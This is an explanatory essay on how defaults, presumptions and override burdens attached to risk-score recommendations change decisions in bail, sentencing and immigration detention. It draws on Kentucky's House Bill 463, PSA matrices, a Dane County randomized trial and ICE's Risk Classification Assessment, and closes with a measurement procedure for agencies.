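# How defaults, presumptions and the cost of overriding determine whether human review changes decisions made with risk scores

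## Scores, recommendations, defaults and the cost of overriding them

A risk score is a number, computed from facts about a case, that predicts an outcome such as a rearrest or a missed court date. Courts, immigration agencies, schools, hospitals and benefit offices give these scores to a reviewer, the judge, officer, teacher, doctor or clerk who makes or confirms the decision. Someone also has to write a rule for what the reviewer should do with the score and how much trouble it will be to do something else. That rule may well affect decisions more than the score does, though most argument about risk scores is about how accurate they are and for which groups they err. Much of the evidence comes from American bail courts.

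When police in Kentucky arrested someone for theft in 2012, a judge had to set bail within a day. Bail is the set of terms on which a defendant may leave jail and wait for trial at home. Under money bail, somebody must deposit a sum before the jail releases the defendant. Under unsecured bail, the defendant owes the sum only if he breaks the terms, usually by missing court. Release on recognizance requires only a promise to come back. Unsecured bail and recognizance both count as lenient bail because neither requires a payment before release. The judge worries that the defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date, which courts call a failure to appear.

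Some defendants given money bail pay it and go home, while others cannot pay and stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail after a Kentucky judge set his bail at $7,500 in 2018.

### One defendant, four arrangements

In 2012, Kentucky's checklist had twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. The man arrested for theft has another case pending (7 points), has missed a court date before (2), has misdemeanor convictions (2) and cannot verify that he has lived locally for the past year (2), so his score is 13. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges heard only the risk level. If the man had also been unable to show a means of support, one more point would have made him high risk.

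In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) describes four arrangements, ordered from least to most reliant on an algorithm. The man could face any of them with the same 13 points.

1. No score. A court officer telephones the judge with the man's name, age and charges and the police account of the incident. The judge decides in a few minutes.
2. Score only. The judge also hears "moderate risk". Nobody has laid down whether people at moderate risk should go home.
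3. Score with a recommendation. The judge hears "moderate risk" and hears that state policy for moderate risk is lenient bail. Money bail remains possible. Kentucky moved from the score alone to this arrangement with a law of June 2011.
4. Automatic rule. Everyone who scores below 14 leaves without paying, and no judge considers the case.

The automatic rule is no mere theoretical endpoint: Albright (2025) lists a separate working paper on an automatic pretrial release program.

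The step from a score to a recommendation is the easiest to overlook, because the two usually arrive together and are both called "the algorithm". Albright describes a recommendation as a normative mapping from predictions to actions. The man scores 13 on the checklist, but whether that is low enough for release depends on how many missed court dates a state will accept to keep a given number of people out of jail. Kentucky's legislators drew their line at 14. Albright estimates that a line at 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and that a line at 2 would have meant the state wanted more money bail than before. With the same score of 13, the man gets a recommendation of lenient bail under Kentucky's line but would not under either of the others.

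Many American courts use another tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity. According to the *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, the PSA itself does not include a recommendation. Local policymakers write a matrix, a grid that turns each pair of scores into a level of release, and these matrices differ. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts a defendant who scores 4 on both scales at level 4 of 5, release under intensive supervision. In Calaveras County, California, the Superior Court and Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts the same pair at level 1, its lowest. The Calaveras grid also gives the odds for that pair: a 73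 percent chance of appearing in court and a 68 percent chance of staying free of arrest. Officials in the two places thus chose different levels of release for defendants with about the same odds.

The tool's backers also don't control which recommendations a locality attaches to its scores. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, APPR advises against recommending money bail or detention in any matrix, but acknowledges that many sites recommend money bail anyway.

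### Defaults, presumptions and the override burden

A default is the outcome that follows if the reviewer does nothing further. Every arrangement has one, even if it uses no score. For example, a detained man stays in jail if no judge gets to his case. A recommendation does not necessarily change the default. Under an advisory rule, the reviewer sees the score or recommendation and may ignore it without giving a reason. A presumption is a default that the reviewer may set aside only on stated grounds or with a reason.

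An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation, and the override burden is what overriding requires of the reviewer. The reviewer may have to give a spoken or written reason, get a supervisor's approval, file a report, or undergo review by a higher body. In Kentucky after June 2011, the burden was minimal. According to Albright, a judge could set money bail against the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the telephone.

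Albright's spectrum puts advisory rules and presumptions in the same position, a score with a recommendation. This is too coarse for anyone drafting a rule, because it groups a judge who can disregard a recommendation without explanation with one who must get a superior's signature. It is better to treat that position as a range along which the burden of overriding rises. At the far end, the burden is so heavy that nobody overrides the recommendation, and the presumption has the same effect as an automatic rule even though it formally allows overrides.

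A rule's name is a poor guide to how binding it is. APPR calls the levels in its matrices "presumptive" and warns localities to limit the kinds of exceptions they allow, because too many exceptions would leave the rule with little effect. But it also calls the matrix a guide and tells judicial officers to weigh the charge, the lawyers' information and the defendant's circumstances. Such a matrix is an advisory rule unless a county also requires officers to give reasons for departing from it.

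### How a rule changes a decision

The familiar explanation is that it informs the reviewer. The judge takes the man with 13 points for a worse risk than he is, hears "moderate", and thinks again. A score can do this unaided. A recommendation can do it for a reviewer who has not seen the score, but a judge who already knows that the man is at moderate risk learns nothing more about him from hearing that the policy for moderate risk is release. (This is slightly too quick. The word "moderate" comes with no probability attached, so a judge might infer from the policy that moderate risks are smaller than they sound.)

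A rule can also make disagreement more work by requiring the reviewer to write a reason or find a supervisor. Every override requires this work, whether or not it turns out to be wise. The work matters most in close cases, because a judge who is nearly indifferent between money bail and release will not fill in a form to get the one she slightly prefers. The rule can therefore change a decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant.

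Recommendations also affect how much blame a judge faces for a bad result. McKay explains that everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then misses court, but nobody finds out when a judge jails one who would have come to court. A judge who cares about reputation therefore leans towards money bail. A recommendation of lenient bail takes away some of the reason to do so, because part of the blame for a bad result now falls on the legislature that issued it. A recommendation of detention leaves a judge who releases the defendant more exposed to blame than if there had been no recommendation.

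McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this sort of penalty. Their reviewer suffers an extra loss only after departing from the recommendation and turning out to be wrong. Blame differs in this way from the labor of overriding, which the reviewer must do whether the override is right or wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess add that the penalty is probably larger for some errors than for others. A doctor who orders a needless test against the algorithm's advice may annoy an insurer, while a doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice suit.

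The evidence that reviewers think this way is partly anecdotal. Albright cites New York judges who announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law compelled them to. She also cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. Better evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), which studies bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. An election makes a visible mistake more damaging to the judge without changing how informative the score is or how much effort an override takes.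 But a judge who fears the voters might detain more high-risk people even without a recommendation, so the finding is consistent with the blame account but doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the change.

The remedy depends on which of these is operating. A more accurate score will not help a judge who already believes the defendant is safe but fears criticism in the press.

### Adherence is not effect

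Adherence is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation. It is appealing mainly because an agency can compute it from its own files. But it includes cases in which the reviewer would have made the same decision anyway, so the recommendation had no influence. The effect of a recommendation is the difference between what reviewers decide with it and what they would have decided without it.

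Consider three invented courts. Each decides 100 cases, and the recommendation in every case is lenient bail.

| Court | Lenient bail without the recommendation | Lenient bail with the recommendation | Adherence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 cases | 90 cases | 90% | none |
| B | 40 cases | 70 cases | 70% | 30 points |
| C | 70 cases | 70 cases | 70% | none |

Court A has the highest adherence, but the recommendation has no effect there. Courts B and C would file identical compliance reports, although the recommendation changed 30 outcomes in one and none in the other. They differ in how many lenient decisions each court would have made without the recommendation, but an agency's files do not contain that number once the rule is in force.

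A randomized trial can measure how often a judge's decisions match recommendations the judge hasn't seen. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers computed a PSA-based recommendation for every case in the study but showed it to the court in only a randomly chosen half of the hearings. The recommendation was non-binding and was for either cash bail (the county's form of money bail) or a signature bond (release on recognizance). By the paper's counts, decisions matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9 percent) when the judge had not seen it and in 716 of 948 (75.5 percent) when the judge had. An auditor with only the second figure would report that the court follows the tool three times out of four, but showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points,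 with a standard error of 2.0.

Some of that small average effect may have come through the lawyers' arguments, since the lawyers on both sides saw the recommendation whenever the judge did. The average can also hide larger changes in particular groups. The trial's final summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reports that among defendants with a new-criminal-activity score of 5, signature bonds fell from 58 percent of cases to 45 percent when the court had the recommendation.

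### Finding the effect without a trial

Few governments randomize their rules, so researchers mostly rely on natural experiments, in which a change of law or a cut-off in a formula happens to apply a rule to some cases and not others.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in cases a new rule covers with the change over the same period in cases it does not cover. If lenient bail rises from 30 to 50 percent among covered cases and from 10 to 15 percent among the rest, the estimated effect is 20 minus 5, or 15 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, so the estimate will be biased if something else affected only one group at the same time.

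Regression discontinuity compares cases whose scores fall just on either side of a cut-off. Defendants with 13 points and defendants with 14 pose nearly the same risk, so if only those with 13 get a recommendation of lenient bail, a sharp gap between the two groups' outcomes suggests that the recommendation caused it. This inference holds only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off, and in Kentucky the risk label also changed there, from moderate to high. The result applies to defendants near the cut-off, not to someone with a score of 2.

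## Choosing which outcome to measure, and for how long

Whether a rule appears to work can depend on which outcome is measured, from what starting point, and how soon. Kentucky's House Bill 463, the June 2011 law that attached recommendations to the state's risk levels, led to a large change in judges' bail orders within months. The change in how many defendants got out of jail was much smaller and disappeared within a few years.

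### What House Bill 463 required

Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown for a decade, and by 2010 it was straining the state budget. In February 2011 the legislature passed a bill that took effect on June 8. Judges then had to consider a defendant's risk level, which had previously been an optional part of the telephone call. They had to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to, which could be just a few words. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

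Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, call this a "presumptive default", but a judge still had to order each release. Kentucky's separate automatic release program does not require a judge. The recommendation was still far from existing practice. Albright calculates that about 90 percent of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, while judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent.

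### Bail orders changed more than releases

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from 2009 to 2016. The share of defendants granted non-financial release, which is roughly what Albright calls lenient bail, rose from 21 percent to 34 percent. The share who actually got out of jail within three days rose only from 63 percent to 67 percent.

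So 13 more defendants in every 100 no longer had to pay for their release, but only 4 more went home, mainly because many of those spared money bail would otherwise have been given a small bail and paid it. The table converts Stevenson's percentages to numbers per 100 defendants. It assumes that everyone granted non-financial release left jail within three days, which slightly overstates how many did, because another pending case can keep a person in jail.

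| Of every 100 defendants | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Granted non-financial release | 21 | 34 |
| Not granted it, but out within three days | 42 | 33 |
| Still in jail after three days | 37 | 33 |

Before the law, 42 of the 79 defendants without non-financial release (53 percent) got out quickly anyway. If the law made no difference to the defendants who still faced money bail, about 9 of the 13 whom it spared (69 percent) would have got out quickly even with money bail. On these figures, judges tended to give up money bail for defendants it was less likely to keep in jail, as one would expect if they started with those for whom they would have set low sums.

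The same totals could also arise if judges released more than four extra people in every hundred but set higher bail for some of the rest, who then could not pay. The net change would still be four. An agency that recorded only the type of bail could not distinguish the two explanations, so it should record the amount as well.

The nine who would have paid, or their families, kept their money, and some of the nine probably spent fewer hours in a cell because they didn't have to wait for a relative to find it. A legislature that objected to charging people for their freedom could fairly count all thirteen as successes. But Kentucky's legislators adopted the law explicitly to reduce jail and prison populations, as Stevenson and Doleac point out, and by that standard only the other four were successes.

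The Intercept (2020), reporting on Stevenson's study, adds that release without bail increased more for defendants at low or moderate risk. This fits the law, which gave judges a new recommendation only for those defendants. But defendants within these two levels differ widely. According to Albright, before the law judges granted lenient bail in 60 percent of cases with a score of 0 and in 18 percent of cases with a score of 13, just below the high-risk line. If every judge had followed the recommendation, the rate would have risen by 40 percentage points at a score of 0 and by 82 at a score of 13.

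### Release within three days is also a stand-in

When bookings and lengths of stay are steady, the average number of people in jail equals the number booked per day multiplied by the average number of days each is held. The share released within three days does not show how long everyone else is held. Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail, would count the same as someone released on the fourth day.

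The same four-point rise can therefore reduce a jail's population by very different amounts. Suppose a county books 100 people a day, and 63 of them leave after one day while 37 stay for 30 days. The jail holds 1,173 people on average. If four of the 37 now leave after one day, it holds 1,057, a fall of about 10 percent. But suppose those four would have left on day five without the law, while the other 33 stayed for 30 days. The population then falls from 1,073 to 1,057, or 1.5 percent. Real stays vary far more than in this example. An agency that wants to reduce its jail population should count days in jail per person booked.

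Jail population is also an imperfect measure, because many things besides the bail rule affect it. House Bill 463 had about 150 pages and 110 sections, and one of its changes required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Those citations could have lowered the jail population even if judges had ignored every recommendation. The count of bail orders is therefore useful too. If the orders do not change, the rule has not affected judges' decisions. If the orders change but the jail population does not, judges have complied in cases where compliance made little difference to the population.

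Stevenson also found that missed court dates and arrests before trial increased after the law. Some increase was to be expected, since a defendant in jail can't simply fail to appear and has little opportunity to commit a new crime outside. A change in missed dates therefore needs a stated denominator. A rise per hundred defendants may reflect only additional releases, whereas a rise per hundred *released* defendants suggests that the released group has become riskier or has less reason to return to court.

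Dropping money bail could do the latter. A defendant who has paid a deposit loses it if he misses court, while on non-financial release he has less at stake, or nothing. Suppose that 10 percent of people with a deposit miss a court date and 15 percent of people without one do. In the table's hundred defendants, the four newly released people would add 0.6 missed dates and the nine who would have paid anyway would add 0.45. Almost half of the increase would then come from people whose release the law did not affect. Whether deposits have an effect of this size is an empirical question, but an evaluation that measured only releases would miss any such effect, because it would count the nine cases as unchanged.

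### Whose 63 percent?

A baseline is the value of the outcome before the rule, for a defined group of people. That group is easy to misreport. Stevenson's article reports a rise from 63 to 67 percent for all defendants, but her brief with Doleac reports the same rise for low- and moderate-risk defendants only. The article should take precedence because it is the full analysis. The brief's own chart also supports it, since the title, "Kentucky's Pretrial Release Rate Before and After Reform", doesn't limit the group by risk level.

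The brief's main estimate depends on which defendants the 63 percent release rate covers. Stevenson and Doleac write that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, and would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the recommendations in all cases. The 37 appears to be 100 minus 63, the share of defendants still in jail. If 63 percent is the rate for all defendants, that share includes high-risk people, and full adherence would not have released them because the law did not recommend it.

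Albright's figure for the size of the two lower risk levels allows a rough correction. The calculation assumes that 90 percent of defendants were low or moderate risk and that 63 percent of all defendants were released within three days. If no high-risk defendants were released in that time, the rate among the others was 70 percent, and full adherence would have added 30 points. If high-risk defendants were released as often as everyone else, the rate among the others was 63 percent, and the brief's figure of 37 points is right. High-risk defendants were presumably released less often than others but sometimes were, so the gain for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have been between 30 and 37 points. Across all defendants, full adherence would have added 27 to 33 points. The actual gain from judges' decisions was four points, or 12 to 15 percent of that.

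The correction uses a 90 percent figure from a different sample, so it is not very reliable. But even with the correction, most of the releases that the legislature recommended did not happen, as the brief concluded.

The baseline for bail orders also depends on the sample. Stevenson's baseline for non-financial release is 21 percent and Albright's for lenient bail is 32 percent, both for Kentucky at around the same time. Albright counts only first bail decisions, made by district judges, from interviews that concerned a single case. The sample also excludes offenses for which House Bill 463 directed police to issue citations. Both baselines may be right for the cases they cover. But an agency that compared Albright's 32 percent before the law with Stevenson's 34 percent after it would wrongly conclude that the law had raised lenient bail by two points. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's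 *Disparate Justice* reports money bail in nearly 60 percent of the state's cases. That would leave around 40 percent without it, more than Stevenson measured even after the jump in 2011, which is another reason not to combine figures from separate counts into one trend.

The citation rule makes it hard to keep a baseline comparable even within one set of records. If police stop booking people for minor offenses, the remaining defendants are, on average, less likely to be released. Suppose 20 of 100 arrests are for minor offenses, and judges release 18 of those 20 defendants and 45 of the other 80, for a release rate of 63 percent. If police instead issue citations in ten of the minor cases, nine of which would have ended in release, judges release 54 of the remaining 90 defendants, or 60 percent. The rate falls even though judges would decide each case the same way as before and fewer people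 are in jail. Albright dropped the citation offenses from both periods to avoid this problem.

The usable baseline period before the law was also very short. Kentucky changed how it calculated the risk score on March 18, 2011, so a "moderate" from 2010 does not mean quite the same as a "moderate" from that April. Albright therefore starts the sample on March 18. The legislature had already passed the bill by then, so a judge who knew about it could have begun to adjust. Albright finds no sign that lower-risk and high-risk cases were diverging between March 18 and the start of the law, which is reassuring, but that period is less than three months long.

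### The gains wore off

By January 2016, about four and a half years after the law took effect, more than half of the increase in non-financial release had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The small increase in releases disappeared faster. Stevenson and Doleac write that the release rate fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years, and it was still below that level in 2015.

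Evaluators working in the first few months would have found a 13-point rise in non-financial release and very likely recommended the law to other states. Officials who want to correct mistakes and funders who want results have good reasons to evaluate early, but a rule that depends on reviewers' cooperation has its strongest effect when it is new. Judges have just heard about it, and pretrial officers have just started mentioning it on every call. Albright later estimated that the recommendation and the accompanying changes raised lenient bail by about half for lower-risk cases, but that estimate uses decisions only up to June 2013 and doesn't cover what happened afterward.

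The light burden of overriding probably contributed to the decline. A judge who said "flight risk" in June 2011 and heard no objection learned that the phrase was enough, and overriding was no harder in 2015. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told The Intercept that judges were "overriding the findings of the risk assessment tool". Stevenson and Doleac emphasize elections, which give judges more reason to fear the visible mistake of releasing the wrong person. That pressure existed before 2011 and throughout the period, so it does not by itself explain why behavior changed and then changed back, but it helps explain the level judges returned to once the law had become familiar.

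However, judges' return to old habits can't fully explain the release rate. Some of the gain in non-financial release remained in January 2016, so if nothing else had changed, the release rate should also have stayed a little above its old level. Instead, it fell below that level. Release must have become less likely for people who still faced money bail, or the kind of people who came before the judges must have changed. Higher bail amounts would have the first effect, and removing minor cases through citations would have the second.

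A release rate below 63 percent in 2015 does not prove that House Bill 463 reduced releases, because the rate might have been even lower without the law. The longer an agency tracks an outcome, the less it can infer from its original baseline about what would have happened without the rule, and the more it needs a comparison group that the rule does not cover. High-risk defendants could serve as that group in Kentucky, but they made up only about a tenth of cases, and the state used the same checklist to classify them only until June 30, 2013.

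### The average judge and the actual judges

Statewide figures also don't show how much individual judges differed in their responses. In the brief's Kentucky data, the median judge granted non-financial release to 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the presumption almost two-thirds of the time. (This figure is unrelated to the 37 points from full adherence.) Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent of such defendants, and others almost never did.

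An average follow rate of 37 percent could come from a court where every judge overrides the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases, or from one where roughly a third of the judges always follow it and the rest never do. In the first court, judges broadly agree that the cut-off is in the wrong place or find it equally easy to ignore, so the drafter should reconsider the cut-off or the override burden. In the second, it makes more sense to ask the judges who never follow the recommendation why they don't. Kentucky was somewhere in between, with rates that varied widely among judges.

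Virginia adopted a risk assessment for sentencing in 2002 to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk and divert them from prison or jail. Diversion could mean probation, a community sanction or, for someone facing prison, a shorter jail term. Stevenson and Doleac report that the diversion rate among eligible offenders was 34 percent before the tool went statewide and 33 percent after. The strictest judges diverted about 20 percent of the offenders recommended for diversion, and the most lenient diverted almost 70 percent. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* likewise finds that the use of risk assessment varied widely in Virginia's sentencing data, and its survey found judges divided over whether it belongs in sentencing at all.

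A high override rate does not prove that a judge ignores the rule. Stevenson and Doleac note that some Virginia judges may have wanted to divert more people but felt that their area lacked alternatives to jail, although diversion was also low in many of the most populous counties. A judge might also see harder cases than her colleagues. A low override rate does not prove that the recommendation influenced a judge either, so the relevant comparison is with her own rate before the rule.

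Rates based on few cases are also unreliable. If a judge's true rate of lenient bail is 37 percent, the rate observed in a random 20 cases has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so two judges who behave identically could easily appear 15 points apart. With 200 cases, the standard error is a little over 3 points. An agency should wait until it has closer to 200 cases before asking a judge to explain herself.

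### Whom the overrides fall on

After House Bill 463, the gap in non-financial release rates favoring white defendants over Black defendants grew from about 2 percentage points to about 10, even though the law applied the same recommendation to everyone at the same risk level.

Stevenson's explanation is mostly that judges in rural areas, where a larger share of defendants are white, changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. Once she accounted for differing regional trends, she found no effect of risk assessment on racial disparities in pretrial detention.

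A gap of this size can arise without any judge treating people differently by race. In an invented example, two counties have 100 defendants each. The rural county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and the urban county has 50 of each. At first, judges in both counties grant lenient bail to 20 percent of each group, so there is no gap. Then the rural judges raise their rate to 40 percent for both groups, while the urban judges stay at 20 percent. Across the two counties, 46 of 140 white defendants (33 percent) and 14 of 60 Black defendants (23 percent) now get lenient bail, a gap of about 10 points.

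Albright's earlier paper on the same law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), also found that judges in whiter counties responded more. But geography did not explain everything, because the same judge, in the same period, was more likely to override the recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant. Albright suggested that judges may interpret the same risk label differently depending on the defendant's race. A judge who hears only "moderate" has to guess where the defendant falls in the range from 6 to 13 points. In later slides on Kentucky, Albright compares defendants with identical scores, which rules out the possibility that the Black defendants simply had higher scores within that range.

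These findings conflict less than they appear to because they concern different outcomes. Stevenson examines whether the law changed disparities in detention, and a defendant who pays money bail is not detained. Albright examines the bail order itself, comparing defendants at the same risk level before the same judge. Before the law, the same judges may already have set money bail more often for similar Black defendants, when there was no recommendation to override, so unequal overriding after 2011 does not show that the law created the inequality. Most likely, uneven adoption across counties accounts for much of the jump in the statewide gap, and there was also unequal treatment within courtrooms, possibly long-standing.

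*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, attributes the disparities to the risk assessment tools and proposes more research, education for judges and perhaps a complete overhaul of the algorithm. An overhaul would do little if urban judges are not following the recommendations, or if judges override more often for Black defendants than for others with the same score, because judges could continue to do either with a new tool. Education might help, and so would requiring judges to justify their overrides to someone who can see the pattern across cases.

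New York City has a similar pattern. Hell Gate, a local news site, reports that a Data Collaborative for Justice study found judges depart from the city's release tool more often for Black and Hispanic people. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges set bail at a rate 51 percent higher for Black people than for white people. That is a relative difference, so the underlying rates could be about 10 and 15 percent or about 40 and 60 percent. Violent felonies also vary in seriousness, so a fair comparison would need to match the charges. But an agency that publishes only its overall override rate would not know there was a disparity to investigate.

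### A procedure for setting up the measurement

An agency has to do most of the following before the rule takes effect, because it cannot later recover data it did not record.

1. Write down the final outcome that the rule should change and the people it covers. For a law that aims to shrink the jail population, this could be days in jail per person booked, with missed court dates and new arrests alongside it. Count the reviewers' orders as well, including any bail amounts.

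2. Record the baseline for at least a full year, ending before the legislature or agency announces the rule. Break it down by score and by reviewer. Keep the facts that go into each score as well as the score itself, so that if the formula changes, analysts can recalculate old and new cases on the same scale.

3. Track the outcome for at least five years, using the same definitions throughout, and report it every year. Follow a group that the rule doesn't cover over the same period, and note the date of any other change that could affect who reaches the reviewer.

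4. Log every override with the reviewer, the location, the defendant's score and demographic group, and the reason given. Compare groups within the same reviewer and risk score before comparing them across the whole state, and compare each reviewer with his or her own record from before the rule.

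## Deciding which way the default points and whom it covers

A risk score can rank defendants by how likely they are to miss court, but it can't determine how many of them a state should release. Some agencies don't have to choose a cut-off. Albright gives the example of programs that score homeless people by need and offer them the available housing in that order, so the number of homes determines the cut-off. Nothing comparable determines how many people a court may release, so whoever writes a bail rule has to choose a cut-off, decide what the rule recommends on each side of it, and decide which cases to exclude.

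### Kentucky's cut-off in numbers

Of every 100 cases in Albright's Kentucky sample, about 90 scored below 14, and House Bill 463 recommended lenient bail in all of them. Judges had been granting it in 32. If every judge had followed the recommendation, lenient bail would have nearly tripled, although the state had not changed the way it measured risk. Recommending lenient bail only for scores below 4 would have kept the total at about 32, because about 32 cases scored 3 or lower.

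A line at 4 would have matched the number of lenient decisions but not necessarily the people who received them. Judges heard at most the risk level, which was the same for scores of 3 and 4, so they were not dividing cases at that line. Suppose they granted lenient bail in 16 of the 32 cases below the line and 16 of the other 68. The table shows what several rules would then produce if judges followed every recommendation and decided the remaining cases as before.

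| Rule | Lenient bail per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 32 |
| Lenient bail below 4, no recommendation from 4 up | 48 |
| Lenient bail below 4, money bail from 4 up | 32 |
| Lenient bail below 14, no recommendation from 14 up | 90 or slightly more |

With the line at 4, also recommending money bail above it takes lenient bail away from 16 defendants. Albright's remark that a line at 2 would have meant the state wanted less lenient bail depends on there being such a recommendation. Kentucky recommended nothing for defendants above its line. If it had drawn the line at 2 and still recommended nothing above it, judges would have set lenient bail slightly more often, unless they took the lack of a recommendation as a hint to set money bail.

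A legislature may want more releases than judges order even if both weigh the harms the same way. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant, once out of jail, misses court or is arrested again, and *q* the chance that a defendant given money bail can't pay and stays in jail. Let *M* be the harm of that misconduct and *D* the harm of detention. The expected harm is *pM* under lenient bail and *qD* + (1 − *q*)*pM* under money bail, because a defendant who pays gets out and may still miss court or be arrested again. Lenient bail therefore does less harm whenever *p* is below *D/M*.

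In Albright's model, nobody blames a judge for misconduct that follows money bail, so the judge compares *pM* with *qD* alone and grants lenient bail only when *p* is below *qD/M*. If detention is 40 percent as harmful as misconduct, and half of the defendants given money bail can't pay, the legislature would want lenient bail whenever the chance of misconduct is below 40 percent, but the judge would grant it only below 20 percent. This calculation ignores the money that families lose and any effect of a deposit on whether people come to court. To use such a threshold, a drafter needs to know the rate of misconduct at each score.

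### How immigration officials removed release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people while the government decides whether to deport them. In 2012 it began using the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that combines database records with an interview. The tool rates each person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high, and attaches a recommendation to each of the nine combinations. A supervisor then makes the final decision. In *Punishing with Impunity*, Koulish and Evans (2021) reconstructed the grid of recommendations from records obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The table shows how many of the nine combinations led to each recommendation, and what share of all final decisions ended in release or an offer of bond.

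| Period | Release | Left to a supervisor | Detain, bond offered | Detain, no bond | Final decision: release | Final decision: bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to December 2013 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8.0% | 14.2% |
| February 2015 to October 2016 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5.7% | 2.7% |

In February 2015 ICE stopped recommending bond for anyone, and offers of bond almost vanished. People who were legally eligible for bond usually had to wait weeks to ask an immigration judge for it. Removing the recommendation probably caused much of the drop, but the table can't prove it, because ICE was also detaining a different mix of people by then, with fewer in full immigration court proceedings.

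ICE was partly adapting the tool to its own officers. Its January 2014 notice to field offices listed reducing supervisors' overrides of the recommendations as one aim. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, count 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016 and find that officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. An agency that edits its recommendations to please such officers will get them to follow the recommendations more often without changing many decisions.

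The agency also wrote policy into the score. From February 2015, anyone who had entered the country without authorization after January 1, 2014 received 14 points for flight risk, and 9 points counted as high. A person could lose one point each for living with close family, spending six months at the same address, serving in the military, having a spouse or child with US citizenship, and owning property. Someone with all five still had 9 points. This person was rated likely to flee mainly because the Obama administration had made recent arrivals a priority for enforcement.

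On June 5, 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied the change with a regression discontinuity in time, which uses a date as the cut-off instead of a score. This design suits the case because enforcement was changing throughout the period. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a report on the New York City area, describes a surge of low-risk immigrants into custody under Trump's policies. A gradual shift like that would distort a comparison of whole years but should matter much less for decisions a few days apart.

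The share of decisions that ended in release, outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers became only slightly more likely to override those recommendations. When officers ordered a release against the recommendation, supervisors overruled them more often than before, so the few extra overrides did little to offset the change.

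Before June 2017, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations, yet releases fell by half when ICE removed those recommendations. A recommendation can therefore influence decisions even when reviewers usually reject it. For example, suppose the tool recommends release for ten people and officers release four, but would have released only one without the recommendation. Adherence is 40 percent, and the recommendation accounts for three of the four releases.

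The study is good evidence that ICE cut releases by revising its software, but it is less clear how much of the fall came from removing the recommendation. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scoring at the same time, and Hausman could not measure the two effects separately. The new version also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so some people lost the chance of a decision made without any recommendation.

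Hausman suggests that the recommendations may also have carried extra weight because ICE officers answer to supervisors, whereas a Kentucky judge does not have to please the legislature to keep a job. Officers almost never overrode the tool to release someone it had recommended detaining, and Hausman knows of no other setting where that is true.

Kentucky's legislators changed their default in a public statute, while ICE changed its default in software, and Reuters reported the change the following year. Even after that report, accounts of the change conflicted. VICE's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quotes a statement that the tool could still make recommendations on bond. The scoring rules that Koulish and Evans obtained are better evidence for the period they cover, and they include no bond recommendation after February 2015.

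By 2019, according to Koulish and Evans, ICE was detaining nearly every migrant without bond, whatever their risk level. There appears to be no comparable public record of what the tool recommends in 2025 and 2026, so it is unsafe to assume either that the 2017 settings remain in force or that ICE has restored release.

### A presumption based on the charge

Congress wrote defaults that point in both directions into the Bail Reform Act of 1984. Release is the general default in federal courts, but the Act attaches a presumption of detention to certain charges. The main ones are drug offenses with a maximum sentence of ten years or more, some firearm offenses, and sex offenses against minors. The charge and its maximum sentence trigger the presumption, whatever the defendant's risk score. (A second presumption, for some defendants who committed an earlier offense while on bail, probably covers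 less than 3 percent of cases.)

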